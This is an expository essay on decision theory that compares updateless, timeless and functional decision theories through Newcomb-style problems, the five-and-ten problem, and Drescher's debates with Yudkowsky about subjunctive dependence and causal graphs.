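In August 2009, Wei Dai's forum post *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposed a way to evaluate the options without a graph or a list of facts to ignore. Dai treats the agent's way of deciding as a program S, which receives an input X containing all her memories and sensory data and returns an output Y. He treats the world as a larger program that runs S wherever her decision makes a difference. To evaluate Y, the agent works out how the world program would run if S returned Y when given X. The theory became known as *updateless decision theory* (UDT).

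Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor could be written as a world program with four steps:

1. Run S on a description of the boxes, and record the answer as the prediction.
2. Put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the prediction is "one box".
3. Run S on the same description, and record the answer as the choice.
4. Pay out the contents of the chosen boxes.

If the agent puts "one box" in place of S at steps 1 and 3, the program pays $1,000,000. If she puts "two boxes" in both places, it pays $1,000. She therefore takes one box, without using a causal graph.

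Dai handles the numbered acts the same way. The world program outputs 6 if S returns A6 and 7 if S returns A7. The agent replaces S with the instruction "return A6", runs the program, and gets 6. She never considers why S would have returned A6, so she can't make the bad inference.

Substitution is harder if the predictor uses a different program that always gives the same answers as S, because replacing S in the text of the world program would leave that other program unchanged. Dai says that the choice of an output has logical consequences for such programs too. To find them, he assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which gives a probability to each way the world might run for each possible output. The agent then picks the output with the highest expected utility. Dai doesn't say how the subroutine works, and he lists uncertainty about mathematics as an open problem.

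The name "updateless" comes from how the theory treats observations. Dai's example is a puzzle called *counterfactual mugging*. An agent has $100, and a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks her for the $100. If it lands tails, he gives her $10,000, provided that he predicts she would have paid on heads. Her expected final balance is:

- Pay on heads: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050
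- Refuse on heads: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100

She pays even after seeing the coin land heads. She learns from the coin which input S has received, but she doesn't use this to rule out the world where it landed tails. Drescher gave similar advice to the agent who finds the large box empty because of a random event. With a less reliable predictor, she should still pay if paying on heads raises the probability of getting $10,000 on tails by more than one percentage point.

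### Does the "mathematical intuition" hide a graph?

Yudkowsky doubted that Dai had avoided using a graph. The subroutine has to recognise that an output of "one box" is related to the contents of the box, and Yudkowsky thought this was what a causal graph is for. He proposed splitting the subroutine into one part that would invent a causal graph and another that would update the graph for each output by Pearl's rules. He admitted that the first part was "still magic". Dai asked him for a problem that the updateless theory couldn't solve without a graph.

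In reply, Yudkowsky granted that an agent who could run all of reality except herself as a program might not need a causal graph. She could insert each possible output and see what happened. But real agents are part of the world they reason about. A computer's transistors exert a slight gravitational pull on everything around them, and that pull depends on their states as they compute. An agent running on those transistors can't simulate her surroundings exactly while leaving a gap for her own output, because she would have to finish her own computation before she had carried it out.

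*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the general difficulty. Traditional models of rational action assume that the agent is separate from its environment and knows how its actions affect it. An agent inside its environment isn't given this knowledge. Dai's world program avoids the difficulty because its author has already marked every place where S occurs. Physical objects carry no such marks, so an agent in the real world would have to find those places before it could substitute anything.

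Yudkowsky also thought that the agent would still need something to stop the inference about A6, no matter how cleanly it was separated from the world. Dai, who had by then read a paper by Pearl, answered that he *wants* to assume that A6 is better than A7 while predicting. When an agent supposes that it chooses A6, it should predict that a very similar agent facing the same decision will choose A6 too, and the assumption that A6 is better explains why. Once the prediction is complete, the program drops the assumption and calculates the utility from the prediction alone.

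This protects the later calculation but not the prediction itself. If the subroutine is also given that A6 is worth 6 and A7 is worth 7, its assumptions contradict each other during the prediction. It could then predict a payoff of a million from A6, and the program would keep that figure after dropping the assumption that produced it. Direct substitution avoids this because running a program with a new value involves no reasoning about where the value came from. But Dai needs the subroutine for the cases that direct substitution can't handle.

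Another participant suggested that the imagined agent who chose A6 may believe that A6 is best, and that the real agent can note this belief without sharing it. Yudkowsky answered that this would require an exact rule for which conclusions the agent may carry over from the imagined case to her own beliefs, and that Pearl's surgery is such a rule. He also said that a formalism for logical uncertainty that served the same purpose without causation would be very interesting. His argument therefore shows that the agent needs a rule to limit her inferences, but not that the rule has to use a causal graph.

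### Supposing that a mathematical statement is true

Yudkowsky and Soares give a formula for FDT without a graph:

- FDT\*(*P*, *x*) = the act *a* that maximises E(*V* | true("FDT(*P*, *x*)" = *a*))

The operator true( ) takes a mathematical statement and changes the agent's probabilities to describe a scenario in which the statement holds. One example is the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false. Both are unproved statements connected with prime numbers. If the twin prime conjecture is true, the "if" part of this conditional is impossible, and philosophers call such a conditional a *counterpossible*. An agent who follows FDT can't avoid counterpossibles, because logic fixes what her decision function returns on given inputs, so any other output is impossible.

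Nobody has a satisfactory definition of the operator. The ordinary conditional probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A, so it is undefined when the agent knows that A is impossible and gives it probability zero. Some functional decision theorists hope to extend conditional probability to false mathematical statements, but Soares and Fallenstein worry that conditioning on the agent's output would bring back the problems of EDT. For example, an agent who is almost certain to take the $1 might again treat taking the $100 as a sign of a cosmic ray.

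Asking "What if I made my decisions with a different function?" doesn't avoid the impossible supposition, even though an agent could have had a different function. Yudkowsky and Soares test the question on Newcomb's problem, where the predictor studied the agent's actual function, *d*. If the agent imagines having another function, *f*, while the predictor still forecasts the output of *d*, the forecast doesn't match the imagined choice. To make them match, she must imagine that the predictor forecasts as if *d* behaved like *f*, which again requires supposing that *d* returns something it doesn't.

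So Yudkowsky and Soares fall back on a graph. They say they use graphs because graphs are simple and easy to visualise, and that they rely only on the independence relations the graphs imply between variables. They expect any other formalism with the same relations to recommend the same acts.

### Searching for proofs

Another version of the updateless theory replaces the undefined operator with ordinary logical proof. Soares and Fallenstein observe that an agent who could trace how her output affects every other algorithm would not need a graph, since a world program is itself an algorithm. Their procedure takes descriptions of the world and the agent and lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it goes through the agent's options and looks for a proof, in standard arithmetic, that choosing the option implies the outcome. It returns the first option for which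 it finds a proof.

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, it begins with $1,001,000. Neither option provably leads there, because the prediction and the choice come from the same algorithm. It moves on to $1,000,000. If the algorithm returns "one box", the predictor fills the box and the agent collects the million, and this has a straightforward proof. So the procedure returns "one box". (Strictly, the procedure looks for the best *policy*, a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation, but the agent observes nothing relevant here.)

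The procedure does not need to be given the locations of the agent's copies. If the predictor runs the same algorithm in another programming language, a proof connecting the two programs is enough to identify the copy. But the procedure depends on whether such a proof exists, which no computer can always determine, so Soares and Fallenstein offer it as a definition of the best choice rather than a practical method. It also handles chance poorly, because it searches for proofs of definite outcomes.

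An agent that chooses by proof can get a poor result even when its proofs are correct. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, due to Vladimir Slepnev, in which a human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote; otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent follows the proof-based procedure and can simulate the human completely. The human knows only that the agent is a very good predictor, so he writes 9 and expects it to adjust. The agent proves that writing 1 is its best option and does so. In its proofs, it treats the 9 as fixed, although the human wrote 9 only because of how he expected the agent to respond.

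### The five-and-ten problem

Using logical proof to evaluate hypothetical actions has a more basic defect. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. An agent that proves it will not take $10 can therefore prove that taking $10 would get it nothing, or a million dollars, or anything else.

The five-and-ten problem shows how this could go wrong in the easiest decision imaginable. An agent may take either $5 or $10. It searches for proofs of what it would get from each option, and when it has a figure for both, it takes the option with the higher one. The sensible pair of figures is $5 and $10. But consider a different pair of statements:

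- If I take $5, I get $5.
- If I take $10, I get $0.

If the agent finds a proof of this pair first, it takes the $5. Both statements are then true, the second only because the agent doesn't take the $10. An agent that knows its own program can therefore prove that if it finds a proof of the pair, the pair is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, if a system can prove that a statement is true whenever the system can prove it, then the system can prove the statement. So a proof of the pair exists, and an agent that finds it takes the $5 instead of the $10.

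*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* illustrates the flaw using an agent that will do something fatal if it can prove that it will, and will otherwise drink coffee. By Löb's theorem, the agent finds such a proof and dies. A proof that you will do something is no reason to do it, but the agent in the five-and-ten problem in effect treats such a proof as a reason to take the $5.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the argument that such an agent must take the $5 uses "the agent proves it" in two senses, since a proof may exist in the system without the agent's search finding it. The objection is fair. The sensible pair of statements, that taking $5 yields $5 and taking $10 yields $10, has a short proof, and an agent that found it first would take the $10. But an agent whose choice depends on the order in which it searches proofs doesn't have a sound way of evaluating its options.

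Soares and Fallenstein's procedure avoids this problem because it considers the best outcome first. To go wrong, it would need a proof that taking $5 leads to $10, which amounts to a proof that it doesn't take $5. If it found one, it would immediately take the $5, contradicting the proof. So if arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists, and the procedure takes the $10. They credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with the general result that the procedure picks the option with the best provable outcome when it evaluates its own choice.

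This protection disappears when the procedure evaluates another agent. Suppose an agent can answer High, Medium or Low for 3, 2 or 1 points, and its whole program is "answer Low". Arithmetic proves that the agent never answers Medium, and therefore also proves that if it answers Medium, it gets 3 points, so the procedure may name Medium as the agent's best option. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether such a program has any more options than a rock with "Low" written on it. But Yudkowsky's causal theorist Bob had to evaluate other people's choices as well as his own, and a good account of "would" should cover both.

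Logicians have tried to prevent the problem by keeping the agent from being certain of what it will do. Under the *chicken rule*, an agent takes any option that it proves it won't take, so a consistent agent can never find such a proof. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* reports that the same trouble arises for agents that assign probabilities to mathematical statements instead of proving them. The remedy there is for the agent to take each option at random with a small probability, so that it has evidence about options it normally avoids. That evidence can mislead the agent in Newcomb's problem, because a random choice overrides the agent's own reasoning. If the predictor can't foresee the random choices, the contents of the box won't depend on them, and the agent will learn that taking both boxes always gets it $1,000 more.

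A commenter on Yudkowsky's post wondered whether the agent could use *relevance logic*, in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything and a false "if" part doesn't make a conditional true. This would remove the spurious statement about the $10. It would not block the reasoning of the pedestrian or the agent with the numbered acts, because every premise they use is relevant to their conclusions. They reason from a decision back to its grounds, which is a mistake in choosing even when the logic is valid.

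### What a substitute has to do

A variation on the road makes the requirement definite. The pedestrian is deciding whether to cross without looking, and a car is coming half the time. The driver foresees with 99 percent accuracy whether she will step out, and brakes if he thinks she will. She believes at the moment that she will probably stay on the kerb, so she gives only a 1 percent chance to his braking. Her estimated risk of a collision depends on what she holds fixed:

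| Method | What she assumes if she crosses | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Draw every inference | The road is clear, because she crosses only when it is | 0% |
| Surgery on the act | A car is coming half the time, and the driver probably doesn't brake | 49.5% |
| Surgery on the decision | A car is coming half the time, and the driver almost certainly brakes | 0.5% |

The last figure matches what happens to people who decide in this way. To reach it, she must hold the traffic fixed and let the driver's forecast change with her decision. Dai's substitution gives the same figure if someone has written a world program in which the forecast runs S and the traffic doesn't. The operator true( ) would also give it if its definition held the traffic fixed and let the forecast vary.

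The agent needs a rule that separates the facts that would be different if she decided differently from the facts that would stay the same. The rule must give a definite answer even for decisions that logic rules out, though it doesn't have to be a causal graph. The arrows leading out of the decision node are one way to write the rule down, but Yudkowsky and Soares take them as given, just as Dai takes his subroutine as given.

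## Does the graph preserve what the subjunctive relation says?

Drescher explained one-boxing by a relation between an act and a state of affairs. Yudkowsky explained it by a graph with a node for the result of the agent's deliberation. Whether the graph restates the relation depends on what a restatement has to keep. There are three candidates:

- the recommended acts, so that someone who uses the graph chooses as Drescher advises
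- the truth of particular "would" statements, such as "if I kept my hand down, P would have been false"
- the explanation of why such statements matter to someone making a choice

A theory can preserve one of these without preserving another. EDT agrees with Drescher about the opaque box, but only because taking one box would be good news. A two-boxer could grant that the box would be empty if he took both, and still deny that this gives him a reason to take only one, because he thinks only the effects of his choice count.

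Drescher himself was impressed by the graph. In a 2009 reply to Yudkowsky in the comments on *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, he wrote that TDT struck him as more promising than any other decision theory he knew of, including his own. In the rest of the reply, he translated the theory into his own terms.

### What would be true "if-timelessly"

CDT starts from a physical act and asks what lies causally downstream of it. Drescher calls this what would be true *if-causally*. TDT starts from the output of a computation instead. Drescher pointed out that one can use TDT to define another conditional that starts from the act. Suppose that a particular agent performs a particular act. What would then be true *if-timelessly* is everything causally downstream from:

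- the output of the computation that this agent approximately carries out
- the output of the same computation wherever else some physical system approximately carries it out

An agent following TDT picks the act with the best if-timelessly consequences. Drescher thought this was the same theory expressed differently, though he said he might have misunderstood it.

On the graph, his conditional amounts to a single step backwards. To find what would be true if-timelessly, we go from the choice up to the decision, set the decision to match the supposed choice, and follow every arrow down from there. Because we go no further up, we don't infer a cosmic ray from supposing that the agent takes $100, or a gene from supposing that she chews gum. The conditional also applies only to chosen acts. If an intruder moves her arm, the movement doesn't come from her computation, so there is no decision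 to go back to.

Drescher had several reasons for starting from the act. Other decision theories start there too, so starting there lets us compare them, see that each uses a different sense of "if", and ask which sense is correct and why. He also thought it plausible that people are not built to follow TDT. They think about what would happen if they did this or that, and someone would have to persuade them that TDT's way of answering is best, perhaps after a predictor has already taken her snapshot. An argument that starts by telling them they are abstract computations is unlikely to convince them.

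The equivalence he claimed is more limited than it seems, because he built the if-timelessly conditional out of TDT and the two therefore agree by construction. This doesn't show that the conditional agrees with the relation he introduced earlier with the raised-hand example.

The graph and the subjunctive relation lead to different choices in the version of the gum case where every carrier decides to chew and nobody else does. Drescher's reasoning about the hand seemed to commit him to refusing the gum here, because by that reasoning an agent's risk of death is 89 percent if she chews and 11 percent if she abstains. On Yudkowsky's graph, her decision has no bearing on whether she carries the gene, so she chews.

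The graph and the relation lead to different choices here, although they lead to the same choice in Newcomb's problem. Most people would accept the graph's answer. The graph may correct the relation, but Drescher would need to say where his argument about the hand stops applying.

### Whose choice is it?

Drescher's remaining reason concerns personal identity. In the usual version of TDT, you regard yourself as an abstract computation with one or more physical instances, and ask what that computation brings about. He thought this seemed to require that you first commit to identifying with all the instances. Identifying with another instance is plausible if it is nearly an exact replica of you, but much less plausible if it is a different person.

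Gary Drescher considers a single prisoner's dilemma between himself and Eliezer Yudkowsky. He expects both to cooperate, because at some level of abstraction they carry out the same decision computation. But that computation leaves out who they are. Drescher values his own points and not Yudkowsky's, and the shared computation has no such bias. So he hesitates to identify either player with it, and notes that Yudkowsky agrees. He would rather reason that if-timelessly he chose to cooperate, then so would Yudkowsky. This lets him conclude that the two are in effect acting together, rather than assume it from the start.

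Yudkowsky's treatment of the gum case suggests how people who differ from each other can share a computation. Mary asks what would be best for Mary and Norman asks what would be best for Norman, but these become the same question when "I" replaces each name. In the dilemma, arrows would then run from a single node, the result of the shared computation, to both moves, and from both moves to each player's winnings. Gary and Eliezer consider the same two settings of that node, but each looks at his own winnings.

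Some defenders of the graph instead say that the person doesn't make the choice at all. In *Notes on can you control the past*, comments on an essay by Joe Carlsmith, Soares distinguishes a person from the smaller decision algorithm inside that person. His example is a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best if they both hunt the stag, but a player who hunts it alone does badly. Two players who see this do the same short calculation. Soares says that the calculation governs both players and that neither player controls the other.

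Soares supports this with a variation in which both players must draw a picture that would make a child laugh, with a bonus if the pictures are identical. They will probably fail to match, because each drawing depends on personal details that the other player lacks. The players share only the simple calculation, so Soares denies that he, the whole person, can control the past. In his view, Newcomb's box is full because the algorithm takes one box, and he happens to be a person who follows it.

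Carlsmith wasn't persuaded to feel this way. He identifies with his full self, so if a squid-person ten light years away shared his algorithm, it would still seem to him that *he* controlled something very distant. But he found Soares's way of talking coherent, and suspected that they would soon be debating how best to use words. When he asked whether Soares controlled the algorithm's output, Soares answered that the algorithm controlled his output. Soares made an exception for people who are still wavering between decision theories. Their choice draws on their personality and on arguments they have just heard, so the person and the algorithm are nearly the same thing.

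That exception covers most of the people Drescher wanted to convince. Someone who is wavering hasn't settled on an algorithm, so she can't begin from its output, but she can begin by asking what would be true if she took one box. For her, Drescher's version better explains why the relation matters. Soares's version better explains why two players' moves are correlated without either acting on the other, which Drescher's conditional presupposes by referring to "the same computation".

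### "Control" and "a choice about"

Yudkowsky described the raised hand as a case of control. The agent is embedded in a fixed mathematical function, namely the one that runs the universe forward from its ancient state, and by deciding she controls what it outputs. Drescher preferred to say that she *chooses* the output or *has a choice about* it, because "control" suggested causing. He compared this to materialists who give up the word "soul" and keep "consciousness". Most people run the two ideas together and use one word for both, so a careful speaker has to drop the misleading word. (He added that causes, unlike souls, do exist.)

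Yudkowsky interpreted the words the opposite way. To him, "choose" suggested that several futures were open, whereas "control" was compatible with determinism. Drescher answered that the alternatives in a choice are only the "if" parts of conditionals, which are also compatible with determinism. Both said the disagreement was about terminology.

Yudkowsky argued that if you are uncertain what your computation will yield, and you draw your graph by Pearl's rules, your decision is the *logical cause* of the million in the box. Drescher reserved "cause" for physical laws, which are special because, together with the initial conditions, they compactly specify everything in space and time. The link from a decision to an earlier prediction is not one of these laws. Yudkowsky asked what physics was if not mathematics, but he conceded that it might be partly right to regard "logical causality" as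 merely a convenient way to organise uncertainty and a useful way to interpret counterfactuals.

If an arrow only marks which variables to recompute, it adds no causal content that Drescher's relation lacks. The explanation of one-boxing is then the same as his, in which the agent takes one box for the sake of the million because the million would be there if she did.

If the arrow really is causal, then CDT was right that only effects matter but left out some of the effects of deciding. Drescher, by contrast, held that one can reasonably act for the sake of things the act does not cause. Both explanations lead to the same choice, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the agent.

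Yudkowsky's later vocabulary brings him closer to Drescher. In his 2010 account, he proposed saying that decisions *determine* the future rather than *change* it, since the future, like the past, only ever has one value. Drescher likewise denied that the raised hand changes anything.

### Which way do the arrows point?

The dependence between two copies of an agent doesn't seem to have a direction the way an arrow in a causal graph does. If either copy had cooperated, the other would have too. For this reason, Leslie thought that what he called quasi-causing was reciprocal.

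The graph represents the symmetry between exact copies well. It has an arrow from the shared result to each act and none between the acts, so swapping the copies would leave it unchanged. The arrows from the result to the acts do have a direction, but there is a good argument for it, since a cosmic ray can make one calculator display the wrong number without affecting the product or the other calculator.

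Computations that are similar but not identical are harder to represent in a graph. For a predictor who is usually right, Yudkowsky drew the arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction. He argued that if someone changed the agent's computation, the predictor would change her simulation to match, but if she changed the simulation, the agent's computation would stay the same. This makes sense for a predictor who has studied the agent, but it doesn't show how to draw the graph for two players who think alike and have never heard of each other.

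Suppose that each of two such players is as likely to cooperate as to defect, and that their moves match 80 percent of the time. We could draw an arrow from your decision to hers, or from hers to yours. Both graphs give a probability of 0.4 that both cooperate, 0.4 that both defect, and 0.1 to each kind of mismatch, so no record of past games could favour one over the other. But surgery on your decision has different results. With Drescher's payoffs, it gives these expected winnings:

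| | You cooperate | You defect |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow from your decision to hers | $79.20 | $20.80 |
| Arrow from her decision to yours | $49.50 | $50.50 |

You get Drescher's advice only if you draw the arrow leading out of your own decision, and the other player gets it only if she draws the arrow leading out of hers. Each drawing works for the person who made it, but a graph with both arrows would have a loop, which the ordinary rules for causal graphs forbid.

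Drescher's conditionals have no such difficulty. "If I cooperated, she would" and "if she cooperated, I would" can both be true, whichever move comes first. A modeller can recover this symmetry by giving the two decisions a common parent. That parent has to represent something, presumably a computation that both players partly share, and the 80 percent figure alone doesn't show that one exists.

### The raised hand as a graph

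The raised hand was Drescher's clearest example of choosing something one doesn't cause, so it is the best place to compare the graph with the relation. P is true of the ancient state if the laws of physics lead from that state to his hand being up now. An ordinary causal graph looks like this:

- ancient state → state of his brain → hand
- ancient state → truth of P

Intervening on the variable for raising the hand removes the arrow into it and leaves P unchanged. In this graph, someone who wanted P to have been true would have no reason to raise his hand.

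The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a bet that puts money on nearly the same question. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, uses it against CDT. You are certain that determinism is true, and you must either raise your arm or keep it down. Let Q be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws together guarantee that your arm stays down. The payoffs are:

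| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Nothing you do causes yesterday's state or the laws, so CDT uses the same probability *c* for Q whether or not you raise your arm. Raising your arm is then worth 11*c* − 1 dollars and keeping it down 11*c* − 10, so raising it is $9 better whatever *c* is. But Q is false if you raise your arm, so you lose a dollar, and true if you keep it down, so you win one. The other two payoffs can't occur. Kment agrees with Ahmed that keeping your arm down is the only rational choice, since raising it is like betting that you are not making that very bet.

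Adding a computation node gives the right answer. You could know all of yesterday's state and the laws and still not know what they lead to, just as you could inspect two calculators without knowing the product. So the result of your deliberation gets its own node, with one arrow to your arm and another to the truth of Q. If you set the decision to "raise", Q is false and you lose $1. If you set it to "keep down", you win $1. Drescher's P works the same way. With this node, the graph implies that anyone who wants P to have been true should raise their hand.

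It also makes his main "would" statement come out true. Others don't survive. Drescher holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary, so if he had kept his hand down, the universe would have been in a physically different state a billion years ago. The graph has no arrow from the decision to the ancient state. That state stays as it was, and what varies is where it leads. Suppose the hand is in fact up, and consider what would have been true if it had stayed down:

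| | Surgery on the act | Surgery on the decision | Drescher |
|---|---|---|---|
| P would have been false | No | Yes | Yes |
| The ancient state would have been different | No | No | Yes |
| The same state and laws would have led elsewhere | No | Yes | No |

This difference can cost money. Kment describes a second bet with the same payoffs, in which Q is about what the laws guarantee given yesterday's actual state. If supposing a different act means supposing a different past under the same laws, this Q doesn't vary with the act, because it concerns the actual past. On a theory that weighs acts by such suppositions, raising the arm again comes out $9 better, although anyone who raises it still loses a dollar. Surgery on the decision avoids this mistake because it varies exactly what this Q is about.

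So the graph does better than Drescher's relation if we read the relation as a rule to keep the laws fixed and change the past. But Drescher never committed to a formal reading. In his talk he said only that you can't reasonably raise your hand without expecting the past state to correspond, and that expectation is enough to win both bets. An EDT agent would say something similar.

You can also win these bets without a computation node. Kment's own rule is to judge each act on the assumption that it is compatible with every fact your decision doesn't causally affect. The rule amounts to EDT if you suppose that those facts settle what you will do, and to CDT if you suppose that they don't. Your final assessment averages the two, weighted by how likely you think each supposition is. Since theories with quite different explanations all recommend keeping the arm down, the graph's success with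 the bet is weak evidence that it has captured Drescher's explanation.

### A contradiction, or a picture of ignorance?

Surgery on the decision is odd in a deterministic universe. Suppose the ancient state and the laws lead to Drescher's hand being up. To consider keeping it down, he sets the decision to "down" and leaves the state and the laws alone, even though the two together rule that decision out.

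A critic can call this a contradiction, since no possible history fits the supposition and ordinary logic lets us derive anything from it. Drescher's version, by contrast, asks us to imagine a possible history in which the hand stays down and the laws hold, but the ancient state is different. The graph would then have replaced an intelligible supposition with an impossible one. The critic can add that a minute after raising his hand, Drescher can still say that P would have been false if he had kept it down. By then he knows how the calculation came out, so his ignorance can't be what makes the statement true.

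The defence begins at the moment of choice, when the agent doesn't yet know which option is impossible. The agent's model includes the decision as an unknown result, but not the billion-year calculation that would rule out "down". Yudkowsky accepts that every option except the one a deterministic agent takes is logically impossible, and says that she has to imagine these impossible worlds in order to choose at all. He objects to imagining a world that one can *see* to be impossible, such as one where two copies run the same computation and get different answers. An agent may be fairly sure which way she will decide, but she doesn't know it as a fact of logic while further thought might change her mind.

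The defender can also point out a drawback of Drescher's supposition. If Drescher had a complete record of the ancient state in front of him, he would have to suppose that the state had been different from what the record shows.

Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, illustrates that drawback. A driver who reads people very well finds a selfish traveller dying in the desert. He will take her to the city only if he expects her to pay him $100 when they arrive. She is now in the city with the money. Under EDT and CDT she should keep it, but under TDT she pays, because if she had decided not to, he would have left her in the desert.

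Soares argues that the contradiction is in the opposing view. If the driver is accurate, nobody is ever in the city without paying, so an agent who pictures herself walking off with the money is imagining something impossible. When she imagines refusing, she ought to imagine being in the desert. Carlsmith replied that an objector will find this "flat out metaphysically wrong", and worse than turning down free money, because it is a false statement about what would happen. Soares agreed that this was a fair objection to his actual view. The objection applies equally to Drescher, who says that a million dollars in plain sight would not be there if the agent took both boxes.

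Surgery on the decision isn't contradictory as an account of deliberation, because the agent works out what would go with each of two results and nothing in her model yet lets her rule out either. But her ignorance explains only why both results are in the model. It doesn't explain why she may set the node instead of waiting to learn its value, and it gives no meaning to "P would have been false" once the hand is up and everyone knows it. Drescher can answer by pointing to another possible history of the universe, but Yudkowsky needs an account of what it would mean for a fixed calculation to have had a different result.

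## What settles which computations depend on which?

To follow TDT or FDT, an agent has to know which other computations depend on hers. In the problems so far, the setup gave her that information. For example, the experimenter copied Andy's mind.

Vladimir Nesov, who took part in the forum discussions of Yudkowsky's theory, asked where the graphs come from. He suspected that any structure able to record which computations depend on which would already contain everything in the causal graph. Yudkowsky conceded that deciding which processes are similar to one's own is a logical problem, not one for causal graphs.

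Nesov also described a limit on this kind of dependence. Suppose a perfect simulation of your mind leaves on a spaceship, and neither of you receives any news. Whatever you decide, it decides too. But if you then learn something the simulation doesn't, the conclusions you draw from that news don't carry over to it. So whether the two decisions match depends on what information each mind has received, as well as on how similar the minds are.

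In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky admits that he had no complete method for drawing the graph when one computation depends on another, is uncertainly correlated with another, or reasons about another without simulating it. He defends this by saying that CDT takes the facts about what would happen as given. The defence is only partly fair, because a causal modeller can test a doubtful arrow by experiment, and nobody can do that with an arrow between two computations.

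### A distant digit of pi

Drescher asked Yudkowsky what it means for one computation to depend on another, and Yudkowsky answered with a test based on inference. Under this test, a computation depends on an agent's decision if, given what she has worked out so far, she can infer new facts about the computation's result by supposing different results for her decision. Two calculators doing the same sum pass the test. In 2010, Drescher published a counterexample in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*.

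The counterexample is a version of his transparent boxes. The small box holds $1,000, and the predictor has two programs. One perfectly simulates the agent to find out whether she would take only the large box if she saw a million dollars in it. The other works out whether a digit of pi is zero, where the digit is picked at random from so far along that the agent can't calculate it. The predictor tells her the digit's position, and she gives probability 0.1 to its being zero. The predictor then fills the large box if either the simulated agent takes only that box or the digit is zero, but not both.

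| | Digit is zero (10%) | Digit is not zero (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Would take only the large box on seeing a million | Large box empty | Large box full |
| Would take both on seeing a million | Large box full | Large box empty |

If the agent sees the million, she knows that either she takes only the large box or the digit of pi is zero, but not both. She can then infer that the digit isn't zero if she supposes that she takes only the large box, and that it is zero if she supposes that she takes both. By Yudkowsky's test, the digit therefore depends on her decision.

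If she has a strong reason to want the digit to be zero, TDT with this test therefore recommends taking both boxes to make it zero. Drescher objects that she has no choice about a digit of pi. The test also goes wrong if she cares only about money. When she supposes that she takes both boxes, the digit becomes zero in her model and the million is still there, so she expects $1,001,000 from taking both boxes instead of $1,000,000 from taking one.

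The comparison is very different if the digit stays fixed. As Drescher points out, 90 percent of the agents who would take only the large box find it full, against 10 percent of those who would take both. If everyone who finds it empty takes both boxes, the average winnings are:

- Would leave the thousand on seeing a million: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100
- Would take both on seeing a million: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

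Wei Dai did this calculation with an extra payoff of a billion dollars if the digit is zero, to represent an agent who badly wants it to be zero. The extra payoff adds $100 million to both averages, so it doesn't change the comparison.

One reader of Drescher's post asked why the agent shouldn't take both boxes after seeing the million, since everyone who does so turns out to have a zero digit. In the original problem with a perfect predictor, nobody takes both boxes and gets the million, but here one in ten of those who would take both does. Drescher replied, as he had about the original transparent boxes, that if the agent took both, the large one would probably be empty. Two-boxers who rejected this argument in the original problem will also reject it here.

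A small change to the example shows the test's flaw without relying on that argument. Suppose the small box holds an invoice for $1,000 instead of the money, and the agent must pay it if she takes the box. Under CDT she leaves the box, and Drescher would leave it too. But if she would give more than $1,000 for the digit to be zero, Yudkowsky's test implies that she should take it. So does EDT, because once she has seen the million, taking the small box would be proof that the digit is zero. The test brings back the flaw that surgery on the decision was meant to remove, because it has the agent pay for good news about something she can't affect.

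### Repairing the graph

Yudkowsky agreed that the example exposed an unfinished part of the theory, and he considered two repairs. One was to build a graph of mathematics itself, with arrows from the facts that make other facts true. The other, which he preferred, was to treat what the agent learns by mathematical reasoning differently from what she learns by observation. She knows that exactly one of the two things is true only because she has looked in a box. The contents of the box should therefore be a joint effect:

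- decision → prediction → contents of the large box
- digit of pi → contents of the large box

Setting the decision in this graph changes the prediction and the contents, but not the digit. Ordinary causal graphs have the same pattern. If a burglar or an earthquake can set off an alarm, someone who hears it and finds no burglar can infer an earthquake, but keeping burglars out doesn't cause earthquakes.

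Drescher doubted both repairs. He asked why a graph of mathematics would have no loops, since many mathematical facts imply each other. He also asked why the agent would need a causal graph if she could already work out what would follow from a change to a mathematical fact. She could then ask directly whether the million would follow from her taking one box.

He objected to the second repair, arguing that the distinction between reasoning and observation fails. Suppose an automatic theorem prover reports that a conjecture is true. The user learns this only by looking at a screen, but it would be odd to forbid her to use the result as mathematics. Now suppose the predictor tells the agent that the laws of physics and the starting conditions of the universe together imply that the million is in the box. This is also a mathematical result, and she can learn it without looking at anything.

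Yudkowsky then suggested asking instead whether some physical process has already finished computing the agent's decision. If one has, she should treat its output as a physical event and draw arrows from it to whatever it affects. He wrote that her decision can control something else only if the correlation between the two emerges "in a way that doesn't involve anyone already computing" the decision.

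Without a rule like this, an agent could control anything. Suppose someone simulates her, looks out of the window, and truthfully tells her that either she will cooperate in her next game or it is raining, but not both. She can now infer the weather from her decision, so by the original test the rain depends on her decision.

Yudkowsky noticed that the new rule also covers a case he hadn't been thinking about. A reliable informant tells a player in the prisoner's dilemma that the other player, X, makes the same move as she does. But X is only a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and the informant learned of the match by simulating her and seeing her defect. What is written on the paper doesn't depend on her decision. The case would be different if she had proved from studying two programs that they give the same output, before knowing what that output was.

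Several readers thought she should cooperate in any case, because the informant has ruled out every outcome except joint cooperation and joint defection. A calculation with Drescher's payoffs shows the mistake. Suppose a coin toss determines what is written on the paper. The informant simulates how the player would respond to the announcement, and makes it only if her move would match the paper. If she hears nothing, she defects. Her two plans are worth:

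- Cooperate on hearing the announcement: 0.5 × $99 + 0.5 × $1 = $50
- Defect on hearing the announcement: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $1 = $50.50

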